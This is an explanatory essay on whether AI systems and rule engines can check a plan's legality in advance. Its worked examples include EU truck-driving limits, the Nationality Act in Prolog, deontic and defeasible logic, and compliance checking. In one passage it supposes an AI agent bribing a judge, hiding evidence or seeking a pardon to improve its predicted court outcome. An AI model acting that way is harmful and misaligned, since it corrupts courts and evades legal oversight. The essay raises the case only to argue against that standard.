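# Can AI systems without general intelligence reliably foresee that a plan would be unlawful?

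## What must a system do to foresee that a plan is unlawful?

A legality check is a judgement, made before anyone carries out a plan, about whether its actions or their consequences would break the law. Here, a plan is a sequence of actions that someone chooses in advance, possibly with branches for different circumstances. Lawyers make legality checks as part of their job, and drivers make them quickly before turning into a one-way street. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to automate these checks, first by translating legal texts into a language that a computer can execute (formalisation), and more recently with models that learn from court decisions or very large amounts of ordinary text.

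A check can miss a violation by passing an unlawful plan, or raise a false alarm by flagging a lawful one. The rate of one error means little without the rate of the other. Software that flagged every plan would miss no violations, but its false alarms would make it useless.

### Where the question came from

In February 2020, a contributor to an online forum asked what would stand in the way of constraining an advanced AI by its probability of breaking the law. The constraint would have to cover lawbreaking whether or not anyone noticed, the contributor added, so the machine would have to predict whether it would break the law, not just whether it would get caught. Those who replied argued over whether this is any easier than building a machine that does what people want.

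The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe developed the idea in a series of informal posts in 2022. He, Ramakrishnan and colleagues published the full proposal in 2025 as *Law-Following AI*, an article in the *Fordham Law Review*. It argues that developers should design AI agents (systems that act through a computer on someone's behalf) to refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high. The agents should also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful orders. The law would place duties on the agents themselves. The article argues that this does not require making them legal persons, and it takes no position on whether the law should do so. Agents would not necessarily have to obey every law, since it matters much more that they refrain from murder than from jaywalking. The article's greatest concern is government use of AI agents, because immunity doctrines often protect officials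 and the state from lawsuits afterward.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, gives four reasons for holding AI systems to law rather than morality. Democratically enacted law has a legitimacy that a developer's own moral principles lack. It comes from a fairly small set of authoritative texts, its prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones, and there are established procedures for resolving disagreements about what it means.

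An agent must be able to tell that an order is illegal before it can refuse it on that ground. Many legal scholars had doubted that machines would ever be able to do this, because they assumed that programmers would have to hard-code each rule in advance. Mark Chinen, for example, wrote in 2016 that machines could be programmed to obey the law only up to a point, since law does not always reduce to a set of decision rules. O'Keefe and colleagues think that this literature underrated machines. They point out that by 2025 the leading language models could already reason about statutes in their original wording "with some reliability", with no translation into code. Those models still made many mistakes, however, and the argument relies on the rate of improvement and on agents much more capable than any that existed when they wrote. Their article does not settle how far a less capable system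 can get.

### A truck driver's fortnight

Suppose a haulage firm's software schedules a driver for 50 hours of driving in each of the next two weeks. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) caps driving at 56 hours in a week and 90 hours in any two consecutive weeks. Each week is within the weekly limit, but the plan is unlawful because the total of 100 hours exceeds the two-week limit by ten.

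A plan can pass every daily and weekly check and still be unlawful over a fortnight. A driver may drive nine hours a day, or ten hours on at most two days of the week. Four nine-hour days and two ten-hour days add up to 56 hours, which is exactly the weekly limit. A program that checks only each day and each week will therefore find nothing wrong with a driver who does this two weeks in a row, even though the total of 112 hours exceeds the fortnightly limit of 90.

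A week runs from midnight at the start of Monday to midnight at the end of Sunday, so a program must total the hours for those fixed weeks rather than for any seven days. The cap applies to *any* two consecutive weeks, so each week is counted with the week before it and again with the week after. If the driver did 45 hours in the week before the plan starts, a first week of 50 hours already breaks the law, however few hours the second week has. To detect this, a program needs the previous week's hours as well as the schedule.

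The firm must also organise its drivers' work so that they can comply, and it is liable for their infringements even when these happen in another country. If it gives a driver a schedule that nobody could lawfully drive, it has arguably failed in its own duty before the trip starts.

Both caps still stood in 2026. The European Union has amended the Regulation several times, but its current guidance for drivers, *EU rules for working in road transport*, gives the same limits of 56 and 90 hours. One of the amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1258* (2024), deals with breaks and rest in occasional passenger transport and with penalties. The rules have always applied to goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, with some exemptions. Since 1 July 2026 they also apply to vans above 2.5 tonnes that carry goods for hire across borders or inside another member state, but this does not affect the driver in this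 example, who has a heavy truck.

This is about as favourable a case for a machine as law offers. The European Union's legislators wanted clearer and simpler rules because, according to the preamble to their text, the broad terms of the previous regulation had made it hard to interpret and enforce.

### Five steps

Even so, adding up the hours is only a small part of the job. A full check has five steps:

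1. Forecast the facts.
2. Find the law that applies.
3. Decide whether the facts fall under its terms.
4. Resolve exceptions and conflicts.
5. Estimate how a dispute would be decided.

The system has to forecast because a plan describes what someone intends, and the law applies to what happens. The Regulation defines "driving time" as the time that the tachograph (the recording device in the cab) registers, or that the driver enters by hand where the rules require it. A timetable of 45 hours is a prediction of the driving time that will be recorded.

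It can be hard to find all the law that applies to a plan, because a plan that satisfies one rule may break another that nobody thought to look up. A driver in the European Union who plans 50 hours of driving and 12 hours of loading in one week is within the weekly driving cap. But driving and loading both count as working time, which is limited to 60 hours a week, so the plan is two hours over. Software that contained only the driving caps would approve it.

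Deciding whether the facts fall under a legal term is trivial when the term is "56 hours" but harder when it is "misleading" or "reasonable". Such words have open texture, which means that some cases remain unsettled even when all the facts are known.

Nearly all legal rules are defeasible, meaning that their conclusions can give way to an exception or a stronger rule. For example, a ten-hour day breaks the nine-hour limit unless the driver still has one of the week's two extensions left. Rules from different sources can also contradict each other, and then something has to determine which one prevails.

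The last step is needed because judges settle what the law means when they decide disputes, and witnesses contradict each other and judges differ. The estimate is close to certainty for a recorded 100-hour fortnight, but it might be closer to even odds for a claim that an advertisement was misleading. In that second case, answering only "lawful" or "unlawful" would leave out most of what the system had worked out.

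In practice, nobody follows the steps strictly in order. Knowing which facts to forecast (the hours, for example, but not the colour of the truck) requires some idea of the law, and a surprising forecast can make another law relevant. Errors also accumulate. If a system gets each of the five steps right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right about 77 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, since real errors are not independent and some cancel out, but good performance on one step is weak evidence of good performance on the whole.

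O'Keefe and colleagues describe a lawyer's job as finding, reading and understanding legal texts, reasoning about them, and applying the results to new facts to predict how cases will come out. That covers everything on the list except forecasting what the plan would lead to. A client who comes to a lawyer after an accident can supply the facts, but when someone checks a plan, the relevant events haven't happened yet.

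### What would make the answer right?

There are two rival accounts of what would make a system correct when it flags a plan as unlawful, and they sometimes conflict.

The older view goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make people suffer if they do, or fail to do, certain things. On this prediction theory, the right answer is whatever an actual court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues see its appeal for AI. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order, whereas a predicted ruling ties the agent to an existing human authority. The theory also has a practical advantage, because testers can compare predictions with the many judgments courts have already issued.

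Predicting how a court would rule is an imperfect test of legality, because many rules never come before a court, including many that bind the executive branch of the US government. An agent might also improve its chances by bribing the judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon, but none of this would make its conduct legal. The proposed remedy is to restrict what may go into the prediction, as American judges already do. When a federal court has to apply state law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive, it makes an "Erie guess" (named after a 1938 Supreme Court case) about how the state's highest court would rule. The court clearly should not base that guess on knowledge that the swing justice takes bribes.

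O'Keefe's 2022 posts proposed judging a plan by what a fair adjudication would conclude if everyone knew all the relevant facts and both sides had equally good lawyers. Waiting for a real judgment is too slow and expensive, so the system should act on its best estimate of the idealised one.

The two standards can give different answers when evidence is missing. Suppose the driver does the 100 hours but the tachograph data are lost. A real court might well acquit for lack of proof, while the idealised court knows about the 100 hours and finds a violation. Anyone who wants machines to avoid breaking the law, and not merely to avoid losing in court, should prefer the idealised standard. But there are no rulings from an idealised court to test a system against. Testers have to use real judgments or expert opinions instead, and a high score against either is only indirect evidence that the system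 judges legality correctly. In some cases the law may be indeterminate, and then the best output is that there is no settled answer.

### Intent and knowledge

Legality can also depend on what the actor intended and knew. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that American lawyers drew up for state legislatures, it is an offence to make a false or misleading written statement to obtain property if the writer knows about the falsehood or is reckless about it. To check sales emails against this rule, a system would need to consider what the writer intended and knew, as well as the emails themselves.

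If an AI agent writes the emails, it is debatable whether it has any state of mind to examine. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could, for example, treat whatever information went into the system as something it "knew", or take its written chain of reasoning as evidence, although that text may not reflect how the system reached its output. They also note that the question often does not need an answer, because an agent that never makes a false or misleading statement while trying to obtain property does not break this law, whatever intentions it may have. Checking a plan in advance for such statements is easier than judging intent, but it produces false alarms because it also blocks honest mistakes that the law would excuse.

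Foresight can itself change the legal position. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, people who act knowing that a consequence is substantially certain count as intending it. So a firm that goes ahead with a plan despite a reliable forecast that it will injure someone can no longer call the injury an accident. By contrast, the driving caps don't depend on anyone's state of mind, so 91 hours in a fortnight is over the limit even if it happened innocently.

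### Three kinds of system

Machines that might do this work fall into three groups. Rule engines are programs that apply rules which people have already formalised. A rule engine will add up the driver's hours correctly every time, but it won't apply any rule that nobody has entered. Models trained for one legal task learn from examples. A classifier, for instance, might train on thousands of past cases from one court and then predict the outcome of the next. Both are narrow systems, meaning that each handles one bounded kind of task. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text and handle many kinds of task, including legal ones. They can attempt all five steps, but that doesn't mean they perform them all well. Engineers can also combine the approaches, for example by having a language model extract the hours from a messy schedule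 and a rule engine add them up.

General intelligence here means the ability to perform most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a capable person. The boundary is vague because "most" and "unfamiliar" are open to interpretation, and researchers disagree about whether any general-purpose model has already crossed it. O'Keefe and colleagues use a stricter notion, the "full AI agent", which matches or exceeds human experts on every task that a person can do at a computer. They observe that such an agent could, by definition, do legal research and reasoning, since nearly all of that work happens at a computer. The question remains open for less capable systems. They also expect legal tasks to be automated sooner than many other kinds of computer work. If that is right, machines could become good at law well before they become good at everything else.

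## How are legal rules and their exceptions written so that a machine can apply them?

A rule engine can check the driver's hours only after someone has formalised the Regulation. The driving caps are easy to formalise, since checking the fortnightly limit only means testing whether the total exceeds 90 hours. Programmers need different techniques for laws that confer statuses such as citizenship, make exceptions to their own rules, or impose further duties on people who have already broken them.

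### Takeovers as patterns

TAXMAN was one of the first programs to apply a statute. The American law professor L. Thorne McCarty described it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1977. It covered the US tax rules on corporate reorganizations, which let shareholders exchange their shares in some takeovers without immediately paying tax on the gain. In a "B reorganization", for example, one company acquires control of another and pays only in voting stock. TAXMAN tried to prove from the facts of a deal that the deal met such a definition. It could distinguish three types of reorganization (*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, 2020).

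The program kept facts and law on separate levels. The facts were plain relations, such as a corporation issuing securities or transferring property, and the statutory rules above them classified transactions as, for example, taxable or nontaxable. In *On the Automatic Transformation of Class Membership Criteria*, Sangster (1979) defined a B reorganization as a network of relations, with rules for how the parts had to fit together. One rule was that whoever gives property in the first transfer must receive the property in the second, since otherwise the two transfers are not an exchange. In her demonstration, the program received a case with five transfers, two relations of control and two pieces of property, and found the only combination that satisfied the whole definition.

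McCarty chose corporate tax deliberately. Law students begin with assault and simple contracts, which they find easy because they already know how people hurt each other and make promises, but a program lacks that knowledge. Corporate tax is hard for lawyers, but it depends less on everyday knowledge because shares and dividends are legal inventions. *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant* (McCarty, 1980) describes them as "drained of much of the content of the ordinary world". McCarty concluded that an expert system for corporate tax was feasible, and he imagined systems that would propose a lawful sequence of transactions as well as analyse one. He also warned that the most important legal rules have open texture, and in the second version of his program, TAXMAN II, he tried to model how a concept such as "taxable income" shifts from case to case.

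### A nationality statute as a program

In the summer of 1983 a group at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic. They used the rule format of Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states what is true and the computer works out what follows. Section 1(1) of the Act provides that "a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement shall be a British citizen", as long as one parent is by then either a citizen or settled in the country. (Commencement is the day the Act took effect, 1 January 1983.) The translation by Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, looks like this in slightly condensed notation:

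```
acquires_citizenship(Child, Date, section_1_1) if
    born_in_uk(Child) and
    born_on(Child, Date) and
    on_or_after_commencement(Date) and
    parent(Adult, Child) and
    qualifies(Adult, Date)

qualifies(Adult, Date) if citizen(Adult, Date)
qualifies(Adult, Date) if settled_in_uk(Adult, Date)
```

The capitalised words are variables, which can stand for any person or date. To work out whether Peter, born in May 1983, is a citizen, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and then tries to establish each of the rule's conditions from other rules, stored facts or the user's answers. It can display the chain of rules that led to its answer, so a lawyer can check the reasoning. When it reaches a vague condition, it assumes that the condition holds and adds a proviso to the answer. For example, it might conclude that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, leaving someone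 else to decide whether he is.

Sergot and colleagues handled most exceptions with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. Section 11, for instance, gives citizenship to certain people who already had the right to live in the country, but excludes some of them. The program's rule for section 11 therefore requires that nothing prevents the person from acquiring citizenship, and the program treats this condition as met if it cannot prove that something does. This is safe only if the program holds all the relevant law and facts, and Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that it is notoriously hard to know whether one has found every provision that bears on a case.

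A program that checks legality will flag lawful plans if nobody has entered the exceptions that permit them. It will also approve unlawful plans, and give a clear explanation for doing so, if nobody has entered the prohibitions they violate.

Negation can be hard to encode, as the Act's rule on abandoned babies shows. The rule treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a naive program searches for a qualifying parent, finds none, concludes that there isn't one, and refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act requires. The program has to distinguish having no evidence that a parent qualifies from having evidence that neither parent does, and only the second should count against the child. The same distinction matters whenever a plan depends on a permit or on someone's consent.

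If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. The Act has no provision for this, and its drafters do not seem to have thought of it.

### Duties that arise from a breach

The Nationality Act mostly determines who has a certain status. To check a plan, a system must also reason about what people must, may and must not do, which is the subject of deontic logic. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951. Deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(A) means "A is obligatory". A is then forbidden if not-A is obligatory, and permitted if not-A is not obligatory.

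In the standard system, O(A) is true if A holds in every ideal world, that is, every world where all duties are fulfilled. It follows that if O(A) and O(if A then B) are both true, so is O(B). It also follows that O(A) and O(not-A) can never both be true, because no ideal world contains a contradiction.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this system fails on a very ordinary story:

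1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O(go).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(if go then tell).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: if not-go then O(not-tell).
4. He does not go: not-go.

The story is consistent, and none of its sentences follows from the others. But the first two sentences imply O(tell), by the first principle, and the last two imply O(not-tell). The system does not allow both, so it wrongly treats the story as contradictory.

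Rewriting line 2 or line 3 removes the contradiction, but the rewritten line then follows from another line and adds nothing. If line 3 becomes O(if not-go then not-tell), it follows from line 1. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any statement about what happens there "if he does not go" is trivially true, including that he then tells his neighbours he is coming. If instead line 2 becomes "if go then O(tell)", it follows trivially from the fact that he does not go. This happens because the standard system defines obligations only in terms of ideal worlds, and those worlds contain no information about what Jones should do once he has decided to stay at home.

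Many legal duties apply only when another duty has been broken. For example, a company must not pollute a river, but if it does, it must report the spill and clean it up. If the encoded version of such rules contained a contradiction, a program checking legality could prove every plan both lawful and unlawful, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

The usual fix is to write the rule as a conditional obligation, O(B given A), which means that B holds in the best of the worlds where A is true. It is then best for Jones to tell his neighbours if he goes and to keep quiet if he stays, and the two obligations no longer conflict. However, the system can't always infer "he ought to tell them" from "he ought to go" and "he ought to tell them, given that he goes", and logicians disagree about when it should be allowed to.

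Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, who work on logic and law, later proposed chains of duties. In the river example, the chain would be "do not pollute; failing that, clean up". A plan to pollute and then clean up fulfils the second duty but breaks the first. Designers have to decide in advance whether the system should accept such a plan. If the aim is to avoid breaking the law, the system should reject it, because cleaning up doesn't make the pollution lawful.

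### The nine-hour day and its exception

Suppose the haulage firm has now cut its driver's schedule to the permitted 90 hours over two weeks, with 45 in each. In the first week the driver is to drive for 10, 10, 10, 8 and 7 hours. The weekly and fortnightly totals are within the limits, so the schedule still has to be checked against Article 6(1) of the Regulation, which limits daily driving to nine hours but allows that limit to be extended twice a week.

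This article contradicts itself if taken literally, as Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018) point out in *When logic lays down the law*. The article's first sentence rules out every day longer than nine hours, and its second permits some. Human readers understand from "however" that the second sentence limits the first, but a program needs that relationship spelled out.

One solution is to merge the rule and its exception into a single statement that has no exceptions. Driving must never exceed ten hours in a day, and it may exceed nine hours at most twice in a week. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, write this for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The core of their version is one line:

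```
all is_leq_10 w && count is_gt_9 w <= 2
```

Here *w* is the list of a week's daily driving times in hours, and && means "and". The first half requires every time to be at most 10, and the second half allows at most two to exceed 9. The firm's schedule meets the first condition but has three days over nine hours, so the plan is unlawful.

This version is unambiguous, and a programmer can prove that software implements it correctly. But it no longer resembles the text of the law, and whenever legislators add another exception, someone has to rework the whole statement.

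Defeasible logic, which the American philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, keeps rules and exceptions apart. A *strict* rule has no exceptions and suits definitions. The conclusion of a *defeasible* rule stands unless something stronger opposes it. A third type, the *defeater*, can block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. Evidence that the tachograph was faulty, for example, undermines the claim that someone drove ten hours but does not prove that they drove less. The programmer also states which rules have priority over which. For the daily limit this gives:

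- S1 (strict): a day with more than nine hours of driving is an extended day.
- D1 (defeasible): an extended day is unlawful.
- D2 (defeasible): an extended day of at most ten hours is not unlawful if the week has had fewer than two extended days before it.
- Priority: D2 beats D1.

To reach a conclusion, the system first looks for a rule that supports it and whose conditions all hold. It then checks that no strict rule proves the opposite, and that every defeasible rule supporting the opposite either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. In the basic form of the logic, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number and length of the rules.

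On Monday the driver does ten hours. S1 makes this an extended day, so D1 and D2 both apply, and D2 overrides D1 because it has priority. Monday is therefore lawful, and so is Tuesday. On Wednesday D1 applies again, but D2 does not, because the driver has already used both extensions. Nothing overrides D1, so Wednesday is unlawful. If the programmer had forgotten to state the priority, the two rules would have cancelled out on Monday, and the system would have drawn no conclusion about whether the day was lawful.

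Lawyers traditionally rank conflicting rules by three principles: a specific rule overrides a general one, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a rule from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority. D2 takes priority under the first principle. If a member state's law allowed drivers eleven hours, the EU Regulation would override it under the third. A program can apply the second and third principles if each rule is labeled with its date and source, and it can sometimes apply the first by checking whether one rule's conditions include all of the other's.

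The principles can also conflict. When a new general law appears to contradict an old specific one, courts often keep the specific one, unless they think the legislators meant to repeal it. Somebody has to interpret the new law before the program can apply the right rule.

### Arguments that attack each other

The firm corrects the first week to 10, 10, 9, 8 and 8 hours and gives the second week the same pattern. It then moves the second week's Monday drive earlier, so that the driver sets out on Sunday evening and finishes on Monday morning after ten hours at the wheel. The drive now falls partly in each week. It is unlawful if it counts toward the first week, where it would be the third extended day, but lawful if it counts toward the second, where it would be the first of two.

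Joosten and Montoya García (2024) point out in *Le Nozze di Giustizia* that the Regulation does not settle which week is correct. Programs for reading tachographs make different choices, and some let the user choose or pick whichever allocation gives the smallest fine, so in effect each program applies a different law.

Formal argumentation is a way of computing what follows when there are reasons on both sides. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed setting aside the content of the arguments and considering only which ones attack which. For the Sunday drive there are at first three:

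- A: The drive is unlawful, because it lasts more than nine hours.
- B: It is lawful, because the driver may extend two days a week. (This attacks A.)
- C: It belongs to the first week, in which the driver has already used both extensions. (This attacks B.)

The cautious procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats until nothing changes. Nothing attacks C, so the system accepts it. C attacks B, so the system rejects B. That leaves no acceptable argument against A, so the system accepts A and its conclusion that the drive is unlawful.

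Suppose the firm adds argument D, that the drive belongs to the second week because it ends on Monday. C and D attack each other. Every argument is now under attack, so the cautious procedure accepts none of them. Dung also defined a bolder method, which looks for the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and counterattack every argument that attacks them from outside. Here those sets are C with A and D with B, one for each reading of the Regulation. A useful check would report both, and the firm could then avoid the problem by starting the drive after midnight.

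In the 1990s the legal theorists Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor added rules and priorities inside the arguments and made the priorities themselves open to argument. If the firm cited an authoritative ruling that such drives belong to the week in which they end, this would be an argument for ranking D above C, and B would then succeed. They also presented the procedure as a game in which a proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it, and the proponent replies. The proponent's replies must defeat the opponent's arguments outright, while the opponent only needs to produce a stand-off. The conclusion is justified if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does.

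This resembles a court case in form, but the program can only weigh arguments that someone has entered or that it can build from its existing rules, so it can miss good ones.

### Catala and LegalRuleML

Some of these ideas are now part of practical programming languages. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala in 2021 for laws that computers already administer, such as taxes and benefits. Programmers and lawyers work through a statute together, writing the code for each passage directly beneath it. The language also preserves the statute's structure of defaults and exceptions. For the driver, the default would be a daily limit of nine hours, with an exception that raises it to ten while an extension is left. The program uses the default if no exception applies, and the exception if exactly one does. If two exceptions apply and nobody has ranked them, it stops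 and reports a conflict. Catala's developers have used it for French housing benefits, among other things. Researchers have also built tools that automatically generate test cases for Catala programs.

LegalRuleML, maintained by the international standards body OASIS, is a format for recording and exchanging legal rules. A separate program has to do the reasoning. Its tags mark a rule as strict or defeasible (open to exceptions), label obligations and permissions, and record which rule overrides which. They can also attach the rule's source, the period it is in force and rival interpretations of it. Researchers have used LegalRuleML to encode the EU's data protection law. Its designers hoped that legislators and businesses would be able to compare and reuse rules without doing everything by hand. Merigoux (2023), in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*, sees this hope as a descendant of legal formalism,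 the old idea that law should follow logical rules regardless of context.

### Defects in Regulation 561

Translating a law can expose faults that ordinary readers miss. A group of logicians, mostly in Barcelona, found a surprising number of faults in the driving rules, even though the EU had written them to be clear and simple. Several of the logicians worked on a project with funding from Formal Vindications, a company that develops software for road transport, so they had an interest in arguing that such laws need formal treatment. But anyone can check their examples against the text of the rules.

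Some of the faults are in the definitions. The Regulation never defines "period", and uses it sometimes for a stretch of time and sometimes for a duration. It defines "daily driving time" as the driving between two daily rests, or between a daily rest and a weekly one. On a literal reading, a driver who works a single shift between two *weekly* rests therefore has no daily driving time, so the nine-hour limit doesn't apply.

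The rules on breaks have a loophole too. A driver must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. If someone drives for a minute, stops for two, drives for another minute, and does this 135 times in a row, the tachograph records only four and a half hours of driving, so the driver has followed the rule despite spending nine hours in the truck without a proper break.

Other defects matter more for planning. A weekly rest that falls in two weeks may count in either one but not in both. If a driver works until midday on Sunday and then rests until the following Saturday, the rest has to count for the first week, which otherwise has none. The second week then has no weekly rest, even though the driver rested for most of it. If the driver starts another such rest the next day, that one can count for the second week, but then the third week lacks one. This pattern can continue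 indefinitely, so the legality of a week can depend on what happened any number of weeks earlier. Jespersen and colleagues call this non-locality. A checker that examines only two weeks can't detect such a violation, and the tachograph records that would prove it may no longer exist, because firms may erase them after a year.

The choice of clock can change the result of applying a rule. The tachograph assigns each whole minute to one activity, generally the one with the longest unbroken stretch in that minute. The rules require the international time standard UTC, but the devices used a computer clock that leaves out leap seconds and differed from UTC by 27 seconds. The difference shifts the boundaries between minutes, so a minute of "driving" can become a minute of "rest". Joosten and Montoya García describe an artificial pattern of stops and starts that counts as five hours of driving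 by one clock and five hours of rest by the other. They report that real differences in recorded driving time are around 8 percent.

The researchers call some of their own points pedantic, and a sensible official would resolve most of them without noticing, but a programmer has to resolve them because the software must do something on Sunday night. Jespersen and colleagues object that this leaves programmers, rather than legislators, to decide what the law is. They suggest writing such laws in precise logical terms from the start, and consider making the algorithm itself the official law. Guintchev and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that most citizens and lawyers cannot read a formal specification and that ordinary language leaves room for common sense.

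A formal specification would also leave some doubt, because a mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification but not that the specification matches the world. For example, a tachograph can measure speed, but a driver waiting at a traffic light is still driving even though the speed is zero. Checking whether the engine is running is no better, since someone may leave it on for the air conditioning while asleep in the cab.

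### Labour and upkeep

Writing a first version can take little time. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Nationality Act's 73 pages into roughly 500 rules in two months, without any expert legal help. The program was an experiment, though, and the group tested it on only a limited number of cases. Direct File, the US tax authority's public system for filing tax returns, cost $16 million and took more than two years, according to Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*. They had language models translate tax forms into code and used automatic tests to find the faulty parts. The best resulting program was correct on all 51 returns held back for testing. But the forms and their instructions are the tax authority's plain-language interpretation of the statutes, so officials had already done much of the legal work.

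Translators also have to spell out what a statute leaves implicit, and *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) notes that this may require a legal expert. For instance, the Nationality Act does not specify when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The Imperial College group chose the moment of discovery, mainly because nobody would know the exact time of birth. Such choices can be reasonable but legally wrong, and no proof can rule this out. Sergot and colleagues compared their rules to mathematical axioms, which are developed by trial and error even though their consequences can be derived rigorously.

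Revising the rules was harder than writing the first draft. Partway through the Act, the group reached a section under which children born outside marriage become legitimate if their parents later marry. Because a man is the legal father only of his legitimate children under the Act, who counts as a parent can change over time. The group had to add a date to the concept of "parent" and revise every rule that used it. Once there were hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy or required major restructuring.

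Amendments cause the same trouble for as long as a system is in use. Keeping the code in the same order as the statute makes the affected passages easier to find, but it also reproduces any poor organisation in the statute. Each conclusion also needs a date, because a plan that is lawful under this year's rules may be unlawful under next year's.

### How much law is worth formalising?

Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford, is one of the main advocates of computational law, the automation of legal reasoning. He thinks modern regulation has become too large and tangled for the people who must obey it. *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (Genesereth 2021) argues that this is partly an information problem, which software can reduce. His standard example is TurboTax, which millions of Americans use to prepare their tax returns without reading the tax code. He would like people to have similar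 help in everyday life, as if a friendly police officer in the back seat mentioned the speed limit or an illegal turn before the driver made a mistake. He favours logic programs because the same set of rules can be used to check a plan, help construct a lawful one and explain why a plan failed.

Genesereth accepts that the method has limits. A rule against vehicles in a park leaves it unclear whether skateboards or low-flying helicopters count, and no legislature can list every exception in advance. In a 2015 paper he restricted computational law to "those cases where such issues can be externalized or marginalized". Externalising an issue means having someone outside the program decide it, as when a human judges "good character" for the Nationality Act program. He also compares formalised law to Newton's mechanics, which is strictly wrong but works for 99.99 percent of daily life, and courts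 can deal with the cases that formalised law cannot handle.

Merigoux objects that this restriction does not seem to limit the ambition. The same 2015 paper imagines someone photographing a wild orchid in the woods of Maine while a phone app warns that picking it is illegal. In his view, researchers in the field have had little practical success since the 1980s because they have tried to build systems that "want it all". Simplifying the law until it fits their logic makes the model much less useful, but adding every complication of real practice makes it too unwieldy to run or maintain. Regulators sometimes make a rule vague on purpose, and contradictory rules can remain in force while people work out an interpretation through argument and compromise. He also worries about proposals for legislators, administrators and programmers to draft laws and code together, because this blurs the separation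 of powers.

Merigoux helped create Catala and does not oppose formalisation. He wants researchers to start from a real need and evaluate their systems properly, and he presents his paper as a personal position that needs more research to support it. The two men would probably agree about a tax calculator, but they disagree about how far the method extends beyond such cases, and Merigoux has the stronger case on that question. A tax office has to run some program anyway, so a clearer one is an improvement even if it is imperfect. An app that decides orchid cases would have to determine whose land the walker is on, which rules protect the plant and whether the walker has a permit, and nobody has shown that an app can do this reliably.

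The comparison with Newton is also weaker than it looks. Physicists know where his mechanics fails, such as near the speed of light, and can calculate the size of the error. Genesereth gives no measurement to support the 99.99 percent figure when he applies the analogy to law, and a rule engine usually cannot detect when a case falls outside the area where its rules work.

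## Can a machine check a whole plan before it is carried out?

A plan with branches can be lawful on one branch and unlawful on another, so a checker has to follow each branch to its end. The haulage firm's schedule now has 10, 10, 9, 8 and 8 hours of driving in each week, which adds up to exactly the 90 hours allowed in a fortnight. Suppose a customer might have a load for the driver to collect on the second Friday. Going home by way of the customer takes nine hours instead of eight. The detour breaks no daily or weekly limit, but it brings the fortnight to 91 hours.

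### Steps, traces and duties

Compliance checking uses an algorithm to test whether a process satisfies a set of formalised legal requirements. Governatori and Rotolo published a logic for this purpose in 2010, and *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2022) uses part of it to define the problem precisely.

The check starts with a model of the process that shows which steps follow each other, which are alternatives and which can happen in any order. Each step has an annotation listing the facts it makes true or false. A *trace* is one path through the process from start to finish, together with the facts that hold after each step. A new fact replaces any earlier fact that contradicts it, and all other facts stay the same.

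An obligation has a trigger that brings it into force, a requirement, and a deadline. An *achievement* obligation is satisfied if the requirement holds at least once between the trigger and the deadline, while a *maintenance* obligation is satisfied only if the requirement holds the whole time.

For example, suppose a contractor plans to mend a water pipe under a road in four steps: put up barriers, dig a trench, mend the pipe and fill the trench. The plan allows the crew to do the first two steps in either order. Two duties apply:

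- Maintenance: from the moment the trench is open until it is full again, there must be barriers around it.
- Achievement: once the trench is open, the crew must fill it before the end of the job.

The plan has two traces:

| After step | Barriers first | Trench first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | barriers up | trench open |
| 2 | barriers up, trench open | barriers up, trench open |
| 3 | barriers up, trench open, pipe mended | barriers up, trench open, pipe mended |
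| 4 | barriers up, trench filled, pipe mended | barriers up, trench filled, pipe mended |

Both traces end with a filled trench, so both satisfy the achievement obligation. But if the crew digs first, the trench is open without barriers after step 1, which violates the maintenance obligation. A program that only checked whether the plan included barriers would miss this violation.

A plan is *fully compliant* if every trace satisfies all the duties, *partially compliant* if at least one trace does, and *non-compliant* if none does. The contractor's plan is partially compliant. It would be fully compliant if it told the crew to put up the barriers first, and non-compliant if it told them to wait until the pipe was mended.

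How many branches of a plan must be lawful depends on who controls the choice between them. The haulage firm can turn down the extra load, so it only needs to identify one lawful branch. If the detour depended on whether a bridge was closed, the firm would need both branches to be lawful.

As a simplification, the definitions treat every deadline as having passed when the plan ends. A duty still open at that point counts as violated, which can cause false alarms. For example, a plan that ends in December would fail the check if it did not include filing the tax return due the following April.

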